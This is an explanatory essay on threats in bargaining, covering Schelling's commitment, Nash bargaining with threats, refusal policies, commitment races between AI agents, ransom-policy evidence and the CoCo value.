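# Surrogate goals, safe Pareto improvements and refusal as defences against threats in bargaining

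## How a threat changes a bargain

Bargaining happens when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. An offer proposes terms that the other side can reject without ending up worse off, as when a supplier asks a shopkeeper for a high price. A threat is a declared intention to do something harmful unless the other side meets a demand, where the one making the threat would not benefit from doing it. For example, a racketeer might tell the shopkeeper that he will break the shop's windows unless he gets a weekly payment. The racketeer is the threatener and the shopkeeper is the target.

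Threats do harm in two ways. Targets give in and lose what they hand over, or they refuse and the threatener carries out the threat. A shopkeeper who always pays people who threaten to break her windows keeps the windows but loses money, probably repeatedly. Refusing every time saves the money, but she loses the windows if somebody makes the threat anyway. A defence that reduces one of these harms can easily increase the other.

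### A worked example

Suppose a threatener demands something from a target, and conceding would mean the target loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. If the threatener carried out the threat, it would lose 2 and the target would lose 30.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, or the threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |
| The target concedes | +10 | −10 |
| The threatener carries out the threat | −2 | −30 |

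Let q be the probability that the target concedes. The threatener expects to gain 10q − 2(1 − q), or 12q − 2, which is positive whenever q exceeds 1/6, so threatening can be worthwhile even when most targets refuse. The target expects to lose 10q + 30(1 − q). At q = 1/2, the threatener expects to gain 4 and the target to lose 20, of which 5 comes from concessions and 15 from threats carried out. Below q = 3/4, threats carried out account for most of the target's expected loss. They also account for all of the waste, because a concession only moves 10 from the target to the threatener, while a threat carried out destroys 32 in total.

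These calculations assume that a threatener whose demand fails will carry out the threat. It is not obvious why it would, since doing so after the target has refused leaves the threatener 2 worse off and gains it nothing.

### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling made this puzzle central to the study of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats from plain statements of one's incentives. A firm that says it will match a rival's price cut, and would do so anyway, is only informing the rival. A threat in the distinctive sense is to do something that the threatener has no incentive to do "either before the event or after". It works only if the target believes it, but the target need not be certain. In the worked example, the target loses 10 by conceding. If it thinks the threatener will follow through with probability r, it expects to lose 30r by refusing,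 so it does better to concede when r exceeds 1/3.

To produce that belief, the threatener needs a credible commitment, which binds its future conduct in a way others can see and believe. Schelling illustrated the idea with a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength" because a party can gain, as the buyer does here, by removing some of its own options.

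He also described a weakness in this device. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Such a commitment holds only if the person who could cancel it is out of reach or has a reputation for never cancelling. Other devices avoid this problem. A threatener can stake its reputation, so that backing down would hurt it more in later negotiations than carrying out the threat would hurt it now. It can also hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other harm from doing so.

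A threat also needs an occasion. A country negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars might want to threaten a punitive change in an unrelated tariff, but it has to postpone the threat if the other country's negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. Schelling constructed two small games that offer no means of making a threat when played separately, and showed that playing them together lets one player extort a concession in one game by threatening a bad outcome in the other.

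### The Nash bargaining solution

Commitment explains how a party gets leverage, but working out how much that leverage affects the outcome requires a theory of which deal the parties will reach. The standard theory comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off, and a deal is efficient if no available deal is a Pareto improvement on it.

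Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers would agree on. He measured each person's gain in utility, a number that expresses the strength of preferences and whose unit is arbitrary. He then imposed three conditions. The deal must be efficient. If the situation looks the same from both sides, the two must gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change their choice. The only rule that satisfies all of this is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

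To prove this, we can choose units so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We then draw a symmetric square around all the available deals, with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the only efficient and symmetric choice. Returning to the real set of deals removes only unchosen points, so (1, 1) remains the answer.

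In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. The difference between 12 and 5 means little because each person's units are arbitrary. When the parties can also pay each other money, and value it alike, Nash's rule gives each the same money profit.

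This model had no threats. Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent, so failure to agree meant only that no trade took place. A threat makes failure worse than that, which changes the split.

Let two parties divide one unit. Without a threat, failure gives each of them 0 and the solution is an even split. Now let one party commit itself to an act that, if bargaining fails, will cost it c and the other party h. The disagreement point becomes −c for the threatener and −h for the target. If the threatener's share is x, its gain over disagreement is x + c and the target's is 1 − x + h. The product of the two is largest when they are equal, which gives

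x = (1 + h − c) / 2.

With h = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the threatener gets 0.7 and the target 0.3. Each is 0.9 better off than if bargaining had failed, so the Nash solution still splits the gains equally, but the threatener has moved the point from which they are measured. The same reasoning applies to the worked example if the parties can negotiate the size of the payment. The product (t + 2)(30 − t) is largest when the payment t is 14, so a threatener that demands 10 is asking for less than the Nash solution would give it.

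### Choosing the threat

The formula takes h and c as given. Nash's later paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), extends the theory to situations involving threats and lets the parties choose their threats. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the procedure in two stages. First, each player declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations together fix the disagreement point. Then the players agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point.

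When payoffs can move freely between the players, player 1 receives (s + d)/2 and player 2 receives (s − d)/2. Here s is the largest total the players can reach together, and d is the lead over player 2 that player 1 can secure in a contest where player 1 tries to widen the gap between their payoffs and player 2 tries to narrow it. The share formula above is the case where s = 1 and d = h − c.

Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which this reveals a hidden advantage. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. The top row gives payoffs of (2, 1) or (−1, −2), with player 1's payoff first, and the bottom row gives (−2, −1) or (1, 2). In the top row player 1 finishes one unit ahead whatever player 2 does, so d = 1 and the solution divides the best total, 3, as (2, 1). The advantage is easy to miss because the set of possible payoffs is symmetric and each player can guarantee itself an average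 of 0 and no more, which makes an even split look natural.

The best threat in this model is therefore the one with the largest difference between h and c, which may not be the most destructive one. Raising the threatener's own cost is thus a form of protection. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to many players and apply it to a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The regulator's position is worth about 25% of total output. If refusing approval without a valid reason carries an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, the figure drops to about 6%.

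A target may have threats of its own. Suppose that in the one-unit example the target can reply by inflicting 0.5 on the threatener while losing 0.1 itself, and that the harms are additive. If bargaining fails, each side now loses 0.7, so the split returns to even. Neither party has gained from its threat, but a breakdown would now destroy 1.4 in addition to the value of the lost deal.

Schelling and Nash, the two founders of the subject, do not entirely agree. Schelling observed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. For example, a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. In the share formula, such a threat, with c above h, would leave the threatener with less than half. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also restates an axiom of Nash's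 that removing some of a player's strategies can never make the game more valuable to that player, whereas Schelling's house buyer profits by giving up options.

Nash's and Schelling's models differ in what a party can commit to. In Nash's model, both players commit to what they will do if bargaining fails, then negotiate the terms. Schelling's successful threatener has also committed to the terms, so the target can only accept them or suffer the threatened harm. The worked example follows Schelling, since its demand is fixed at 10. Which model fits a real case depends on who can make which commitments, which Schelling thought was largely an empirical question. Enforcement is a difficulty for Nash's model too, because the players must be willing to carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that this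 difficulty is much smaller when the same two parties meet repeatedly and can write contracts.

### Why threateners carry out threats

In Nash's model nobody carries out a threat. The parties foresee the harm from failing to agree, so they settle, and the threats affect only the terms. Yet strikes, lawsuits and wars do occur between parties who could work out that a settlement would have left them better off. Wolitzky (2023) writes in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* that most theories of disagreement rest on private information or the imperfect enforcement of contracts.

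Private information is enough to make a fully rational threatener carry out threats. Suppose instead that, in the worked example, three targets in four would lose 30 from the threat, the fourth would lose only 6, and the threatener cannot tell them apart. A demand of just under 6 would succeed every time. A demand of 10 would succeed three times in four and bring in 7 on average, after subtracting the cost of carrying out the threat against those who refuse. The threatener does better with the larger demand, even though it knows it will sometimes have to carry out the threat. The target with only 6 to lose would gain by saying so, but a target with 30 to lose would say the same, so the threatener has no reason to believe either of them.

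When agreements are weakly enforced, a target that pays 10 today may face the same demand tomorrow. If it expects to face two more demands and pay each time, it loses 30 by conceding, as much as if it let the threatener act. A convincing promise to stop would help both sides, but such promises are hard to make. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep silent, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

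A threat can end up being carried out even if each side is only moderately wrong about the other's resolve. A threatener that has truly bound itself may think the target has a one-half chance of conceding, while the target may think there is only a one-quarter chance that the threat is real. Conceding becomes worthwhile for the target at one third, so it refuses. Both act sensibly on their beliefs, but the threat is carried out and they lose a total of 32.

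Bargainers can also make commitments that conflict. Schelling imagined a society where a certain oath binds absolutely and everyone knows it. If two bargainers meet face to face, whoever swears first wins. But if they negotiate by letter, each can sign the oath before the other's letter arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions.

Wolitzky adds a cause of conflict that can operate even when each side knows exactly what the other wants. One side makes a claim that the other cannot see clearly, as when a government builds on a disputed island and its rival cannot tell whether the installation is civilian or military. If the rival accepted whatever it saw, the builder would go further than the rival could tolerate. The rival must therefore sometimes reject the claim, so damaging conflict occurs with positive probability. That probability falls as the rival's view of the claim becomes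 clearer.

Once a threat has failed, the threatener's only reason to carry it out is the commitment to do so, which both parties would then like to undo. In the worked example, dropping the threat (0, 0) and a late concession (10, −10) are both Pareto improvements on carrying it out (−2, −30). But neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the parties can fail to agree on which to choose. Schelling warned that parties may be unable to cooperate in undoing a commitment they both regret.

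### Delegates that can prove their instructions

Many bargainers act through a delegate, a human or artificial agent that bargains on behalf of a principal. Schelling saw the value of a delegate whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. A buyer's agent who can prove they may not go above $16,000 commits the buyer as the bet does, but with no third party to bribe. Software could take this further, since the other side can in principle read the code that determines what a program will do.

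Delegating to programs that can read each other's code helps when the obstacle to agreement is trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. The two copies then cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program.

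Letting programs read each other does not settle who gets the better deal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses the figures, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal can submit a stubborn program that always insists on its own favourite, or a flexible one that does the same except against the stubborn program, to which it yields. A principal who thinks the other will probably be flexible does best to be stubborn. If both reason this way, the meeting never takes place, because each program can read the other but insists on its own slot regardless.

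Delay in verifying the other side's commitments makes matters worse. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, considers two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each does so before it can verify what the other has done, together they claim 120% of the resource and neither can back down. The same problem arises with threats. In the worked example, if the threatener's delegate can prove it will carry out the threat, conceding becomes the target's better choice, but if the target's delegate can prove it will refuse, making the threat brings the threatener only a loss. If both proofs arrive too late to influence the other side, the result is the worst outcome in the table.

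There are three proposed defences against threats. Bargainers can commit to refusing threats, adopt surrogate goals that draw threats toward something harmless, or agree on a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how they bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whichever allowed way they would otherwise have bargained. It is harder to tell how much of this protection remains when the bargainers are human factions and some procedure must combine their values into a single decision. Some factions may want others to suffer for its own sake, so they may lose nothing by carrying out a threat.

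## Committing to refuse threats

The simplest defence against threats is never to concede to one. A target that follows this policy sets q, its probability of conceding, to 0. In the worked example, the threatener expects to gain 12q − 2 from making a threat, so it expects to lose 2 by threatening this target. A threatener who believes the target will refuse does better not to make a threat.

A target with a policy of refusing threats must follow it even when a threatener has committed to carrying out its threat if refused. The target then loses 30 by refusing, but would lose only 10 by conceding. Refusal benefits the target only by deterring threats, and a target that faces a real threat has already missed that benefit. Like the threatener, the target must therefore convince others that it will later act against its own interest. Targets can also use the devices that Schelling described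 for threateners, such as reputation and delegates with fixed instructions.

Even a firm commitment will not deter every threatener. Suppose that with probability p the threatener carries out its threat anyway, because it doesn't believe the commitment or had already bound itself to the threat when it learned of the commitment. The target then expects to lose 30p. A target known to concede always attracts the threat and loses 10, so refusing is better for the target if p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the refuser expects to lose 3 instead of 10. However, refusing makes it more likely that a threat is carried out, and it destroys 3.2 on average, including the threatener's own loss. When the target concedes, its 10 goes to the threatener and nothing is destroyed.

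### Refusing by degrees

A target does not have to refuse every time. In the worked example, threats stop paying once q falls below 1/6, and a similar threshold exists for other demands. Let g be what the party making the demand gains if the other side gives in, c what it loses if the other side refuses, and f what it would have got by behaving fairly. The demand brings in qg − (1 − q)c on average, which is less than f whenever

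q < (f + c) / (g + c).

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind for unfair offers. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Proposers will offer next to nothing to a responder who accepts anything. A responder who rejects everything below 5 gives them a reason to offer 5, but gets nothing from a proposer who believes that 6 to 4 is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts the offer of 4 with probability just under 5/6. A proposer who tries to keep 6 then averages just under 5, so the proposer gains nothing by being unfair, and the responder still gets something most of the time. Small disagreements rarely end in conflict, since a proposer who tries to keep 5.1 is rejected only about one time in fifty.

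The table applies the formula to four demands. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Here a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and each loses 100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is fair and gives each driver 2 on average.

| Demand | Fair payoff f | Gain g | Loss c | The other side can give in with probability just under |
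|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 6 out of 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Keep 9 out of 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5/9 |
| Go straight in Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | 102/105 |
| The threat in the worked example | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1/6 |

In a game of chicken, a driver who insists on going straight risks so much that the demand isn't worthwhile even if the other driver swerves 97% of the time. The threatener in the worked example risks only 2 for a chance of 10, so the target must refuse more than five times in six to deter the threat. If the threatener goes ahead anyway, the target expects to lose about 27, hardly better than the 30 it would lose by always refusing. Partial refusal therefore helps most with haggling and with threats that endanger the threatener, and least when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat.

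An earlier version of the rule does not involve chance. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, imagined two players in four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 8 if both always cheat and 12 if both always cooperate, but one player will agree only to a deal that gives the other 9 and itself 14. Yudkowsky suggested that a player should accept less than its fair 12 only if the other side also gets less than 12, as in a deal worth 10 and 11. The player who held out then gets less than it would have by cooperating, but both still get more than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

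Both versions waste something when two honest parties disagree. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one reader proposed that each side should get what the other thinks is fair for it. If one player thinks 12 each is fair and the other thinks it should be 11 and 13, this gives them 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the second player gets 12 however much it claims, so it loses nothing by exaggerating, and another reader objected that a slightly spiteful player would exaggerate to hurt the first. A small penalty for unfair claims fixes this by making exaggeration reduce the player's own payoff.

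The rule also requires a good estimate of what the other side stands to gain, which Yudkowsky noted has to include its other opportunities. If a rejected proposer can try again once, demanding 6 is worth about 5.8 to it, and the rule no longer discourages the demand. A target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs has to refuse outright to be sure of not rewarding a threat.

### Telling a threat from hard bargaining

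A target has to recognise threats to refuse them. A seller who turns down 4 for a book worth 3 to her can look like a threatener, because she gives up a gain of 1 and denies the buyer a book he wants. She differs from a racketeer because her refusal leaves the buyer no worse off than the baseline in which they never met. A racketeer who breaks a shopkeeper's windows leaves him worse off than that baseline.

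People often disagree about the baseline that separates a threat from an offer. "I will pay you 10 if you do this" and "I will take 10 from you unless you do this" differ only in who had a right to the 10 beforehand. Taxes are like threats in that people who refuse to pay may go to prison, but many taxpayers want the state to collect taxes from everyone. Bargaining rules that have resistance to threats as an axiom face the same difficulty in defining a threat.

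If a target defines threats too narrowly, a clever opponent can design demands that fall outside the definition. If it defines them too broadly, it turns down deals that would have benefited it and may start fights with people who meant no harm.

The target may also be unable to see clearly what the other side has done. Wolitzky used unclear claims to explain some conflicts and also studied repeated encounters between the same two parties. If both see the same imperfect evidence about a claim, the responder can deter excessive claims by rejecting a claim whenever the evidence crosses a fixed line. The responder has a reason to enforce the line because letting a violation pass may trigger permanent conflict. If only the responder sees the evidence, a large class of strategies cannot deter the other side from claiming the whole surplus. A policy of refusal is therefore easier to sustain when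 both sides see the evidence of a violation.

### When two refusers meet

Disagreement about what counts as a threat becomes dangerous when both parties refuse threats. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which sets each party's gain in proportion to the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

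The two rules can give very different divisions. Let A and B divide 100 units of a resource, of which A can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the resource in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is 50 for A and 100 for B, so A gets about 33 and B about 67. If A insists on the Nash share and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they claim about 117 units between them, and each sees the other as the aggressor even though both are following a respectable theory of fairness.

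If each side refused with a probability that rose with the unfairness of the demand, A would accept B's demand with probability just under 3/4, and B would accept A's with probability just under 2/3. They would often avoid a fight that flat refusal would make certain. But DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that committing to fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in this way solves the bargaining problem only under one of two strong assumptions. Either nearly every capable bargainer adopts the same policy, or the other side observes the policy and makes its best response. DiGiovanni doubts both, because a refuser deliberately keeps its policy from depending on the other side's demands to avoid being exploited, and the other side may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding more.

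DiGiovanni raises a related problem for Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, in which each side offers a series of deals that are steadily worse for both until the two series meet. A party that is confident the other will back down may refuse to join the procedure, because the other might demand more if it knows the procedure prevents the worst conflict. The other party could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the first party had stayed out, which is hard to do.

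### The race to commit

Refusal deters only those who learn of it in time, so a target wants to commit before anyone threatens it, and a threatener wants to commit before the target does. Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. He described it for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards", because they yield to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

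Who moves first depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events in time. An agent that works out its opponent's policy before settling its own in effect moves second, even if the two never communicate. Agents therefore have a reason to commit while they still know little, when they are more likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo compares this to a game in which players would collectively gain by waiting but each gains by stopping early. If both agents commit without knowing about each other, they can end up unable to avoid conflict, like two drivers in Chicken who have each thrown away the steering wheel.

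Few disputes between people end in such disasters, but Kokotajlo argues that they could be more common among AI systems. He says software can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and can more easily prove that it has done so. Some AI systems might also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do occur among humans, especially where no authority keeps order. However, he was not certain that the problem was a big one.

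An early commitment is more attractive the more others the agent expects to yield. With the figures in the table, a driver does better by committing to go straight than by tossing a coin only if they are more than 97% sure that the other will swerve. In the worked example, a threatener needs only a 1/6 chance that the target will concede. Aggressive commitments are therefore a bad bet in a population with many refusers, particularly where conflict would badly harm the aggressor. But refusers cannot protect themselves from threateners who misjudge the population or care little about that harm.

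*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an advanced AI could escape commitment races by settling its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and instead claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Whether a better decision theory removes the problem

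Some decision theorists argue that a rational target would refuse threats even with no device to bind it. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that will bring about the best results from its present position. Once it faces a threat that the threatener will certainly carry out if refused, it concedes, because conceding leaves it better off than refusing. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it learned of the threat. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, leads to similar behaviour. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may have predicted, so a target that would concede may have been threatened because the threatener predicted that it would.

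Neither approach recommends refusal in every case. An updateless agent's behaviour depends on its prior, the beliefs it held before learning anything about the case. In the worked example, it will concede if it initially believed p was greater than 1/3.

Soares has argued that agents who follow such theories will gain more than others by cooperating with one another. DiGiovanni replies that a causal decision theorist who expects to face such situations can commit to the same policy in advance, including a policy of resisting exploitation. On this view, an updateless agent doesn't need to foresee each situation, but a well-prepared causal agent could get the same results.

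The problem is harder when two updateless agents meet. If neither lets its demand depend on the other's, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has reason to go straight if its prior makes it likely enough that the other will swerve. Their priors need not match, so both may go straight and crash. An agent can avoid the crash by letting its choice depend on the opponent's demand, but an opponent who knows this can exploit it. Ignoring the demand prevents this exploitation but risks the crash. The agent cannot avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned.

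Defenders of updatelessness answer that an updateless agent need never avoid information, because it can react to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Critics accept this, but say that the earlier self must still decide which facts should influence its later choices, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Greater intelligence may not help, because bargaining against an equally capable opponent may be like playing Go against a copy of oneself, which gets no easier to beat as one improves. These theories can replace an external commitment device, but they do not ensure that two agents' commitments will be compatible.

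### Evidence from ransom policies

Governments have tried refusal for decades. The United States has declined to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973, when the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. The group's demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon publicly refused to give in to blackmail, and the kidnappers killed both men hours later. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the policy to American officials' desire to make the governments of countries where kidnappings occurred take responsibility for freeing the hostages, rather than to an aim of deterrence.

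The strongest statistical evidence is about the effects of paying. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, tracked three series of hostage incidents over time and related them to successful negotiations, violent endings and deaths. Past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they granted concessions. Their model treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimates when that rate changed. Terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

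These results fit the prediction that rewards attract threats, but they do not show that a country can reduce kidnappings to near zero by refusing concessions. Jenkins found stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. RAND's case studies in the early 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and whether kidnappings continued.

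Jenkins also examined the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 356 American kidnapping victims between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s, which shows no clear effect of the policy announced in 1973. The United States and Britain had the clearest policies of refusal and also the most victims. Britain had 149, while France had 143 and Germany 108, and both of those countries are widely presumed to pay ransoms.

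These totals do not show that refusal fails. There may be more Americans in dangerous places, or kidnappers may value them more as hostages or hate them more. Sandler argued in a University of Texas at Dallas release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), that the United States would have had many more victims than the 84 counted since 2001 if it had paid. A fair test would compare the number of kidnappings with the number that would have occurred under the opposite policy, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate that number with statistical models that compare countries and periods, but governments do not choose their policies at random, and there were only about eight recorded kidnappings of Americans a year.

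Researchers also can't easily tell which policy the kidnappers believed they faced. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to help free hostages in Lebanon, and some hostages went free, but kidnappers in Lebanon took more. Families and companies could pay even when the American government would not. According to a New York Times investigation cited in *Four Myths About Ransoms* (2015), European governments that officially denied paying ransoms helped al Qaeda and its affiliates take in at least $125 million. A researcher who classifies countries by their declared policies may therefore misclassify some.

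Refusal can also shift threats to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, the country's guerrillas turned to kidnapping corporate executives, whose employers paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappings stopped only when the military destroyed the guerrilla groups, in a brutal campaign against all opposition. Jenkins concluded more generally that kidnapping depends more on what happens to kidnappers than on what governments offer them, and that it declines where the authorities catch and punish those responsible. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among the terrorists generally did not curb kidnappings, and attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. The two findings may be compatible, since killing some members of a group is different from destroying it or putting kidnappers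 on trial.

The policy may harm the hostages themselves. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western ones. He suggests that refusal may be only part of the reason, because these groups were also intensely hostile to the United States.

Some kidnappers gain from killing a hostage. *Four Myths About Ransoms* gives the example of Gourdel, a hostage for whom the French government might have paid, but whose captors seemed to value him more as a victim in a propaganda video. Other kidnappers want publicity or a shield against attack, which they can get without any concession. If the threatener in the worked example gained 1 from carrying out the threat instead of losing 2, it would expect to gain 1 even from threatening a target certain to refuse. A faction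 that values others' suffering as an end in itself would also have an incentive to threaten such a target.

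## Bargaining rules that do not reward the power to harm

A party that refuses unfair demands needs a standard of fairness, and the standard itself may reward threats. In Nash's model with threats, a party's share grows with the harm it could do if bargaining failed. A target that accepts this share as fair will yield to the threatener without seeing this as a concession. One way to avoid this is to define the fair outcome so that the power to harm doesn't increase a party's share. If both sides bargained by such a rule, neither would gain by acquiring weapons for use in negotiations.

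### The CoCo value

The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is a bargaining rule that rewards threats, and its formula shows where the reward comes from. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) defines it for games in which two players can make binding agreements and pay each other money. The paper splits each game into two parts whose payoffs add up to the original ones. In the cooperative part, each player receives the average of the two original payoffs, so both want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own original payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The CoCo value gives each player the best result of the cooperative part plus whatever that player can secure in the competitive part.

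Their example has two hot-dog vendors in a town where the airport has 80 customers and the beach has 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the first took the beach and the second took the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, which is more in total and averages $340 each. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the first vendor earns $200 more than the second. The CoCo value adds half of that difference to the first vendor's $340 and subtracts it from the second's, giving $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore pays the second $160 to work at the airport.

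Nash's model with threats gives the same split when the players can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai (2013) point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that rules proposed by Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten all give the same result in this setting.

### Why it pays to acquire means of harm

Neither vendor has to threaten anything, since both would go to the beach anyway. The rule looks less reasonable when one party can do harm solely to improve its position.

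Suppose Alice can only make payments, while Bob chooses between two actions. One is worth 0 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and the other is worth 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The largest total is 10, so the cooperative part gives each of them 5. In the competitive part, Bob takes the action that puts him 4 ahead, which adds 2 to his share and subtracts 2 from hers, so Bob gets 7 and Alice gets 3. They reach this split by Bob taking the action worth 9 to Alice and Alice paying him 6.

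Suppose Bob acquires a third action, which is worth −20 to Alice and 0 to him. Taking it would leave him worse off than either of his other actions would, but it puts him 20 ahead in the competitive part, which adds 10 to his share. Bob now gets 15 and Alice gets −5. She pays him 14 to take an action that is worth only 9 to her, and would have been better off if he had ignored her and taken his favourite action.

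Each further unit of harm that Bob can threaten moves half a unit from Alice to him, so an action that would harm her by 200 would bring him 105. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, gives the example of a player who acquires an option that they don't care about but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. That player can demand $500 for not using it.

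As in Nash's model, a threat benefits the threatener less if carrying it out would hurt them more. In a game that Kohlberg and Neyman describe, the top row gives the players (1, 5) or (2, 4), depending on player 2's choice. If player 1 has no other row, the values are 1 and 5. Adding a row in which both players get 0 changes the values to 3 and 3, although player 1 would do worse by playing that row. If player 1 instead gets −1 in one of the new row's two outcomes, the values become 2.5 and 3.5.

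Kohlberg and Neyman see no defect in this, because they use the value to measure what a position is worth, which can help in designing penalties for corrupt officials, for example. In their regulator example, adding a second regulator who must also approve raises the officials' combined share of output from 25% to about 42%. If approval from either one is enough, their combined share falls to about 8.5%. A good measure of the power to obstruct should rise with that power. But if bargainers adopt the measure as their standard of fairness, they have a reason to seek the power to obstruct.

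### Which condition to give up

Kalai and Kalai showed that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. The players' total payoff must be as large as possible. A player who is ahead in every outcome must end up ahead. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value. Adding an action that amounts to a random mixture of existing ones must change nothing. A player must never lose by gaining an action.

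The example shows how the conditions force Alice to pay. Suppose Bob can take only the harmful action, and Alice has a button that gives her −5 and Bob 15. Bob is at least 20 ahead whatever she does, so he must finish at least 20 ahead. The largest total is 10, so he gets at least 15. If Bob then gains his other two actions, he still gets at least 15, because gaining actions can't hurt him. Removing Alice's button restores the original game. Losing an action can't help her, and Bob's other actions still allow a total of 10, so he still gets at least 15. A similar argument from Alice's side shows that he gets no more than that.

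Diffractor argues that the mistake is in the step that gives Bob his other actions, because a sensible rule can leave a player worse off for gaining an action. Alice might reasonably concede a lot to someone who could not help harming her, but that does not mean she should concede as much to someone who could easily do something else. Similarly, in the game of Chicken, sensible opponents will swerve for a driver whose car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of the driver's. Once the driver can steer, opponents can ask for a turn at going straight, which lowers the driver's payoff.

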